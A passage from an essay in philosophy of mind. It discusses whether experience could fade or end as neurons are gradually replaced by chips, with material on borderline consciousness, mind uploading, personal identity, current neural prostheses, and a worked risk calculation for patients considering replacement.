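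Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, sets out four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line separates the conscious from the rest, or some cases are borderline. The first two are hard to believe, and both contradict the claim that living things have experience and other things do not. Of the remaining two, Schwitzgebel finds a sharp line implausible because nearly every scientific theory bases consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares a piece of information or how flexibly an animal learns. An electron in an atom is either in its lowest orbital or not (ignoring superpositions), but few borders in nature are that sharp. He thinks being conscious is more like being green, in that some cases are neither clearly green nor clearly not green.

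He thinks the opposing intuition comes from an unfair demand. People ask what a borderline experience would be like, but any answer they imagine is a definite experience. In his 2021 blog post *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness*, he calls the demand paradoxical. This seems right, since we would expect people to fail to imagine a borderline experience from the inside whether or not there are any.

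Evolution gives a further reason to expect borderline cases of experience. If animals acquired experience through many small changes, it would be remarkable for a first conscious animal to have had an unconscious mother. In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021), Godfrey-Smith says that a gradual origin fits easily with the once popular view that experience is just what cognition feels like from the inside, since sensing, acting and learning developed gradually.

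But none of those things changes between the original person and Robot, so these examples are less like Joe than they first appear. A jellyfish, if it is a borderline case, presumably lies between feeling nothing and feeling very little, whereas Joe lies between feeling nothing and vividly experiencing a packed arena and a headache. Someone can accept that there is no exact point at which simple animals start to have experience and still be surprised by a borderline case right next to vivid experience, with nothing dimmer in between.

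Mogensen's best defence is that anybody attracted to a biological theory already has a reason to accept that experience has no exact end. "Brain activity" is obviously vague, so if experience is brain activity, it has the same vague border. A critic can argue in the opposite direction. If she is sure that experience is always all or nothing, and that life and brain activity are not, she will conclude that experience is neither life nor brain activity. The philosopher Philip Goff has argued along similar lines for panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present even in the simplest things, which leaves no role for life.

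### The same experience, but less of it

Nick Bostrom's 2006 paper *Quantity of Experience* suggests another way Joe could lose something without his colours growing pale. Bostrom argues that when two brains are in exactly the same state there are two experiences, not one, just as there is more pain when two people have a headache than when one does. He suggests that in cases between one brain and two, there might be a fractional number of experiences, all exactly alike. If this idea is applied to the replacement series, Joe's experience would be as vivid as ever, but there would be less of it.

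Mogensen distinguishes Bostrom's view, that Joe has a smaller quantity of the experience, from his own, that it is less *true* that Joe is having it. He also argues that Bostrom's idea does not defeat Chalmers's argument. If a falling quantity always leaves the quality unchanged, then Robot at the end has the experience too. If the quality stays the same until the final step and then vanishes, a vivid experience has suddenly disappeared, and Bostrom does not dispute that this is absurd.

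That may be slightly too quick. If the quantity shrinks smoothly to nothing, the last step removes only a hundred-billionth of the original amount, so such a law contains no jump in quantity. It is harder to understand what the quantity is. A crowd can have half as many headaches, but it is much harder to say what half a headache would be for one man if it hurts exactly as much and lasts exactly as long as a whole one.

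### How life stops

A theorist who ties experience to life has to decide whether experience ends abruptly or has no exact end, and her answer should depend on how life itself would stop. Metabolism can slow by degrees, as it does in a cell short of sugar and oxygen, and some dormant or dying cells are not clearly alive or dead. As neurons are replaced one by one, each remaining neuron keeps its full metabolism, while the brain's total falls by about a hundred-billionth at each step. No single step stands out as the end, so a theorist who requires a metabolizing brain has good reason to prefer Mogensen's account, on which experience has no exact end.

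Autopoiesis looks more like a yes-or-no matter because it involves a closed loop. In an imaginary cell with four components, where A makes B, B makes C, C makes D and D makes A, removing whatever turns B into C would break the loop at once, even if the cell lived on its stores for another hour. That cut-off is not arbitrary. But real cells often have several ways to make what they need, and each depends on how often certain molecules happen to meet, so their loops would usually weaken before they broke.

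A loop that weakens gradually can still collapse suddenly. Let *x* be the amount of machinery in a cell, let the machinery build more of itself with a strength *k*, and let it wear out at a steady rate:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{k x^2}{1 + x^2} - x.$$

With *k* = 2.5 a healthy cell settles at *x* = 2. With *k* = 2.05 it settles at 1.25, and with *k* = 2 at 1. If *k* falls any lower, machinery wears out faster than the cell can replace it, however much the cell has, and *x* falls towards zero. This is only a toy model, but there is a reason to expect a tipping point in something that needs its own machinery to build more machinery. Nobody has given a comparable reason for vividness. The tipping point might even supply the condition that Mogensen could not find, because being alive plausibly requires the ability to keep oneself in a certain state and return to it after a disturbance, and that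 ability can disappear at a threshold.

Replacing neurons would probably not push anything past such a threshold. A neuron gets its sugar and oxygen from the blood, not from other neurons, and if it needs other chemicals from its neighbours, the surgeon can make the chips release them. The threshold matters more once she starts replacing the body. After she has replaced enough of the gut, liver and bone marrow, the remaining tissue can no longer sustain itself, and an organism-level theorist could say that the organism's life, and therefore its experience, ends there. But the artificial organs would keep the remaining cells alive. There may again be no exact answer to whether those cells and the machines around them still form one living thing or are just tissue on life support.

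## What follows for people who merge with machines step by step

People considering machine replacements for parts of their brains, whether for repair or enhancement, will probably have to decide before philosophers agree about the replacement series. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014, excerpted from a longer 2010 paper) describes an extreme version called gradual uploading, in which tiny robots take over the work of neurons one at a time, much as in Shanahan's story about Tononi, until perhaps a computer does all of the person's thinking. Chalmers says the dispute between biological and functionalist theories is crucial to whether anyone should do this, because if the biological theories are right, nobody survives consciously as an upload.

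### What the patient can expect

If experience survives replacement, the patient can accept one accurate chip after another without risking her experience. She may still worry about infection or who can read the data, but people with any electronic implant have those worries.

If a person's experience fades as her neurons are replaced and she cannot tell, every step will seem harmless to her. After each operation she will judge that nothing has changed, whether or not it has, so ten operations give her no more reason to trust the eleventh than she had at the start. If her experience instead ends abruptly, the change is no easier to notice, but a single operation ends all of it.

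If non-living parts cannot do what neurons do, she may get a warning, such as music sounding flat to her or her husband finding her slower than before, and she can stop while most of her neurons are still alive. A slow drift is easy to miss, so her doctors should test her memory, timing and perception before the first operation and compare later results with that baseline. But the warning may not last, because engineers will adjust the chip until patients stop complaining, whether or not that restores their experience.

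If the end of experience is vague, no single step ends it, so the patient can't ask the surgeon to stop just before that step. She can still stop well short of the unclear range. A town council sets a speed limit in a similar way, although there is no exact speed at which a street becomes dangerous. She would have to choose her limit in advance and keep to it, because when she reaches it, the next chip will seem as harmless as the last.

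The advice also depends on what has to stay alive for experience to continue. A patient who believes that neurons must be alive should keep her neurons, and one who believes only that the organism must be alive should worry more about losing her body. Uploading to an outside computer means losing both the neurons and the body.

### Whether she is still the same person

A patient wants to be the person who has experiences after the operation. Chalmers separates the question of whether anyone will have experiences from the question of whether that person will be the patient, and points out that organizational invariance cannot settle the second. A molecule-for-molecule twin of Chalmers would have the same organization and the same kinds of experience as he has, but Chalmers would still be dead if someone killed him and spared the twin.

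It is also possible that the person survives but experience ends. Some philosophers think that a person is a living organism. On their view, Robot, with his living heart and lungs, may be the same person who first lay down on the operating table. If experience also requires living neurons, he would be that person but feel nothing. Chalmers thinks such a life would have greatly diminished meaning and value.

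Philosophers disagree widely about personal identity. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey in which 931 professional philosophers were asked about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact copy from new matter. Thirty-eight percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 percent towards the view that she dies. Among those who thought that identity depends on psychological continuity, such as lasting memories, the figures were 67 percent for survival and 22 percent for death. Among those who thought it depends on the brain or organism, they were 12 percent and 70 percent. The survey did not cover uploading, in which even the kind of matter would change.

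Chalmers's argument against surviving as an upload begins with a scan that leaves Dave's brain unharmed. Afterwards there are two conscious beings, whom he calls BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave, with a right to Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is only a copy when the brain survives, it is hard to see why destroying the brain would turn him into Dave.

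His argument on the other side uses slow replacement. A surgeon replaces 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months with silicon that does the same job. If Dave survives each month's operation, then

$$\text{Dave} = \text{Dave}_1 = \text{Dave}_2 = \dots = \text{Dave}_{100}.$$

One could object that this is a sorites argument and that Dave dies gradually. Chalmers answers that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains would then raise the same worry about everyone. He adds that if Dave stays awake throughout, a single stream of consciousness connects the first system with the last, which he considers an extremely strong reason to think Dave survives. He concludes that gradual uploading is the safest form of uploading and says he would be happy to undergo it himself, but he would hesitate before a procedure that destroyed his brain all at once.

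Chalmers's identity argument should not reassure anyone who suspects that experience needs living cells, because he assumes in it that Dave has the same sort of experience all along. He defends that assumption earlier in the paper with the replacement series. If he is wrong about the series, Dave's stream of consciousness fades or stops and no longer connects him with the upload.

### Whether it helps to go slowly

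Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the speed of replacement makes no difference to identity. In scan-and-copy, technicians preserve a brain, slice and scan it, and build an artificial brain from the scans. Many people think this would kill them but expect they would survive slow replacement. Wiley and Koene assume that both methods work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They compare each method with an imaginary intermediate case, in which artificial neurons sit beside all the living ones and all take over at once when someone flips a switch.

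Switching to an artificial neuron differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance. Each artificial neuron is 10 to 100 microns from the cell it replaces, whereas a brain built from a scan might be across the room. But in both cases the function moves from one place to another, and over a whole brain the small moves add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. Wiley and Koene find it hard to believe that a person survives moves of a few microns but not one of a few metres.

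The switch differs from slow replacement only in speed, and even slow replacement is fast. To finish in 100 days, the surgeon would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second, day and night, and to finish in one day, a million every second. Since the finished brain is the same at any speed, Wiley and Koene see no reason to think that a person survives below some rate and dies above it. They conclude that either both methods preserve the person or neither does, and they favour the view that both do.

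Wiley and Koene's point about distance is convincing, but an identical result proves less than they suggest, because identity often depends on history. Two copies of a novel may be indistinguishable, even though only one is the copy a woman's grandmother gave her. Wiley and Koene would reply that a person is more like the novel than like either copy. That is a substantial theory of what people are, and it leads them to accept that one person could split into two. Someone who rejects it can say that the intermediate stages matter, because in slow replacement each new part works alongside old ones before those are replaced too. Chalmers considers this the best reply for someone who accepts gradual but not instant uploading.

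A brain's history may matter to identity, but it presumably affects experience only through the traces it leaves in the brain. If experience requires living neurons, a brain without any has no experience, whether the surgeon removed them over 100 months or in a day. Wiley and Koene would then be right that the two methods are equivalent, but only because both end experience.

Replacing neurons slowly would at least delay the loss of experience. If experience stops when half the neurons are gone, a patient who replaces 1 percent a month keeps it for about 50 months, and one who finishes in a day keeps it for about 12 hours. Raising the dose of a new drug gradually normally has a greater benefit than delay, because the patient will report side effects before they become serious. But if patients cannot detect the loss of experience, they cannot report it, and the doctor has nothing to act on.

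### What surgeons have put into people's heads

The cochlear implant is the most common device that stands in for part of the nervous system. It bypasses damaged parts of the ear and stimulates the auditory nerve directly, according to NIDCD, the US government's research institute for deafness. Surgeons had implanted about 736,900 of them by December 2019, and the number of recipients reached a million in 2021 or 2022, according to *Equitable access to cochlear implants*, a 2025 article. *Updated Guidelines for Best Practice in the Audiological Management of Adults*, from 2026, cites a review in which people's average word-recognition score rose from 8.2 percent with hearing aids to 53.9 percent with an implant. NIDCD warns that the implant does not restore normal hearing, and recipients take time to learn to use it.

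In deep brain stimulation, electrodes implanted in the brain send pulses into the surrounding tissue. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* that doctors have thousands of patient-years of experience with it in Parkinson's disease. It has done less for memory so far. In a trial of 42 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, researchers stimulated the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus. The trial failed on its main measure, though patients aged 65 or over may have benefited.

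A hippocampal memory prosthesis comes closer than deep brain stimulation to doing a brain region's own work. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*, the proceedings of a meeting on deep brain stimulation, reports that such stimulation usually delivers a stereotyped pattern of pulses, whereas the prosthesis records neurons, calculates what the next neurons in the circuit should do and stimulates them accordingly.

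Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports the first human test. Eight people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures, looked at an image and, after a delay, picked it out from several others. The researchers recorded the neural firing that went with correct answers, built a code from it and played the code back during later trials. Performance improved by 37 percent over baseline in one test and by 35 percent in another, which asked about photographs seen up to 75 minutes earlier. Robert Hampson, who led the study, described the device "not as a replacement for innate memory function, but as a boost to it."

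In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) made five fixed patterns of stimulation for each of 14 epilepsy patients, one each for animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. Memory changed significantly in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and category, and it improved almost twice as often as it got worse. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, memory changed in 37.9 percent of combinations and improved more than four times as often as it got worse. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns were not very accurate. Doctors removed all the electrodes after monitoring the patients' epilepsy.

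Since then, researchers have mostly worked on reading the brain's code more accurately. She, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, present a model that decodes categories of remembered images from the firing of hippocampal cells. Mo and colleagues count only eight patients in tests of the prosthesis that predicts firing in real time, and they complain that people have generalized too much from small groups. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, another review from 2026, calls current approaches to memory "still largely exploratory".

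Ballon (2026), in *From Alzheimer's to PTSD*, describes an experiment that Dong Song, one of the prosthesis's developers, would like to do. A device would write the pattern for a particular memory into someone's brain, although the event never happened, and Song would ask whether the person remembered it. If she said yes, electrical stimulation would have made her sincerely report a past experience she never had. That would be a small real example of the kind of error Joe makes, though Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now.

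None of these devices tests the replacement argument, because each was added to a living brain. The eight patients in the first trial kept their hippocampi, and the prosthesis worked by stimulating living neurons there. A cochlear implant does the job of living cells, but those cells were in the ear. The recipient's brain is as alive as before, so Chalmers and his opponents who think only living things have experience all expect the recipient to hear.

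Surgeons also remove brain tissue, sometimes as much as a hemisphere, but they don't replace it with anything that does the same work. A test would require replacing working neurons on which experience plausibly depends with a device that did everything they did for the rest of the brain. Even then, a patient's report that nothing had changed wouldn't favor either side, because both predict it. But if engineers kept trying to match a region of the brain and patients kept noticing the difference, Godfrey-Smith's doubts about non-living parts would look stronger.

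### An illustrative decision

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.3 in the theory that experience requires living neurons, which means that she thinks it 30 percent likely to be true. If it is true, she expects her experience to stop at a cut-off that is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent of her neurons replaced. If it is false, she expects to keep her experience. After the surgeon has replaced *x* percent, with *x* between 20 and 80, the risk that she has lost it is

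$$0.3 \times \frac{x - 20}{60}.$$

When half her neurons have been replaced, the risk is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percent. Each further percent replaced adds only half a percentage point, so no single month's operation seems very risky.

Two hypothetical people hold these beliefs. One has a disease that will kill her in 2 years, but replacing part of her brain would give her 20. The other is healthy and will live for 40 years with or without a replacement, but he would like a better memory. In this example, only years with experience have any value.

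| Neurons replaced | Risk of lost experience | Patient's expected years, against 2 without treatment | How much better the healthy man's years must be to make up for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0 | 20 | No better |
| 35 percent | 7.5 percent | 18.5 | 8 percent |
| 50 percent | 15 percent | 17 | 18 percent |
| 80 percent or more | 30 percent | 14 | 43 percent |

The patient should accept. Even if she were certain that the life-based theory was true, half replacement would give her an even chance of 20 years, or 10 on average, which is much better than 2. For the healthy man, half replacement is worth the risk only if he thinks the implant will make every remaining year at least about 18 percent better. Even then, he may reasonably refuse to risk his whole mental life for a better average.

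The patient has another advantage if her neurons are already dying. A chip that replaces a dead cell removes nothing living. On most versions of the theory that experience requires living neurons, the disease has already destroyed that part of her experience, and the chip may help the surviving neurons work normally. Mogensen's account is an exception, since it implies that a large silicon part can make it unclear whether she feels anything. The chip would also hide the damage. If her conversation recovered completely, her family would reasonably celebrate, but on a life-based theory she might not have regained the experience she lost.

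The 15 percent figure assumes a sharp cut-off. If experience instead faded evenly as replacement went from 20 to 80 percent, then at the halfway point she would have a 30 percent chance of having lost half of her experience. The average loss is the same, but many people would prefer that risk to a 15 percent chance of losing all of it. If the point at which experience ends is vague, there may be no fact about whether she has lost hers, so 15 percent is not the chance that she has. It is hard to say how much a person should give up to avoid being in that state.

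When she decides beforehand how far to go, she shouldn't count on being reassured along the way that the risk has fallen. Suppose she finds at half replacement that she is still having experiences. She can then rule out every cut-off she has passed, and her credence in the theory should fall from 0.30 to 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. This reasoning is sound if she really is having experiences. But she would do the same calculation and book the next operation even if she had lost them.

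### When everybody does it

Suppose a million people have each replaced half their neurons, and each has a 15 percent risk of having lost their experience. If a drug harmed 15 percent of a million users, about 150,000 would fall ill and doctors could count them. The people with replaced neurons would all say they were fine, whether or not they had lost their experience. A life-based theory is also true either of everyone or of no one. If the cut-off is the same in every brain, there is a 15 percent chance that all million have lost their experience and an 85 percent chance that none have. If the cut-off varies from person to person, there is a 30 percent chance that about half have.

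Chalmers thinks that once partial uploads are common and people have friends and relatives among them who behave normally, few will seriously believe that partial uploads lack consciousness. He expects that belief to seem like the belief that people of another ethnicity or gender are zombies. Shanahan similarly expects people to decide whether human-level AI is conscious by living with it. These predictions about belief are plausible, but if the life-based theory were true, people would become just as convinced, and a whole population could lose its experience without believing that it had.

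A society that took this possibility seriously could encourage some people to keep their brains mostly biological, so that one philosophical mistake could not end experience for everyone. It would need to ensure that people could refuse implants without serious disadvantage. Susan Schneider, who proposed the chip test, worries in an interview with Horgan (*Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*) that people will feel pressure to get implants to compete at work or in college, and says that enhancement should be truly optional.

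Acting on the life-based theory could also do great harm if the theory is false. The woman in the example thinks this is 70 percent likely. If she refuses the operation because of the theory and it is false, she gives up 18 years of life for nothing. A government that banned such repairs would impose the same loss on every patient like her. Worse, people who were sure of the theory might ignore the pain of those who had already had the operation. Someone who thinks the theory is 30 percent likely to be true may sensibly avoid replacing her own healthy neurons. But she should still give a man with a silicon brain an anaesthetic when he asks for one, because by her own estimate he is more likely than not to feel pain without it.

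### Schneider's advice and living replacements

Schneider asks readers to imagine a shop in 2040 called the Center for Mind Design. It sells a chip that makes the buyer a mathematical savant and another that gives her the meditative states of a Zen master. If trials go well, it will also sell a bundle called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Schneider says that if silicon is the wrong material for experience, which she does not claim, anyone who wants to survive should not buy Merge and should be very careful about adding even a single chip.

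She has a separate worry about identity, which she calls "brain drain". If the self depends on a working brain, replacing too much of the brain will kill the person, even if whoever is left has experiences. Unlike Chalmers, she does not treat slow replacement as reasonably safe.

Her advice depends on the circumstances, as in the numerical example. She says that if she learned a brain tumour would kill her in a month, she might make a leap of faith and try some chips, because she would have little to lose. Otherwise she would "stick to slow, biological enhancements". She wants them to be slow to avoid sudden large changes in her abilities, which might threaten her identity. If life-based theories are true, her experience is protected only because the enhancements are biological.

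One way to follow that advice when neurons fail is to replace them with living ones. Surgeons have transplanted dopamine-producing cells, grown from stem cells, into the brains of small groups of people with Parkinson's disease. Someone who thinks that experience depends on living neurons, or on how they signal, has no reason to expect such a graft to end experience. Neither does Chalmers, as long as the new cells function as the old ones did.

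But they may not do it well. The chip in the thought experiment copies everything the neuron it replaces would have done, including responses learned over a lifetime. A new living cell has learned none of those responses and has to grow its own connections. A few such cells in a circuit that controls movement might do a great deal of good. If a surgeon replaced much of someone's cortex with them, even slowly, the patient might keep vivid experience but lose her memories, skills and command of language. Someone who thinks that a person lasts only as long as her memories and character might prefer the chips, since perfect chips would preserve both, whether or not they preserved experience.
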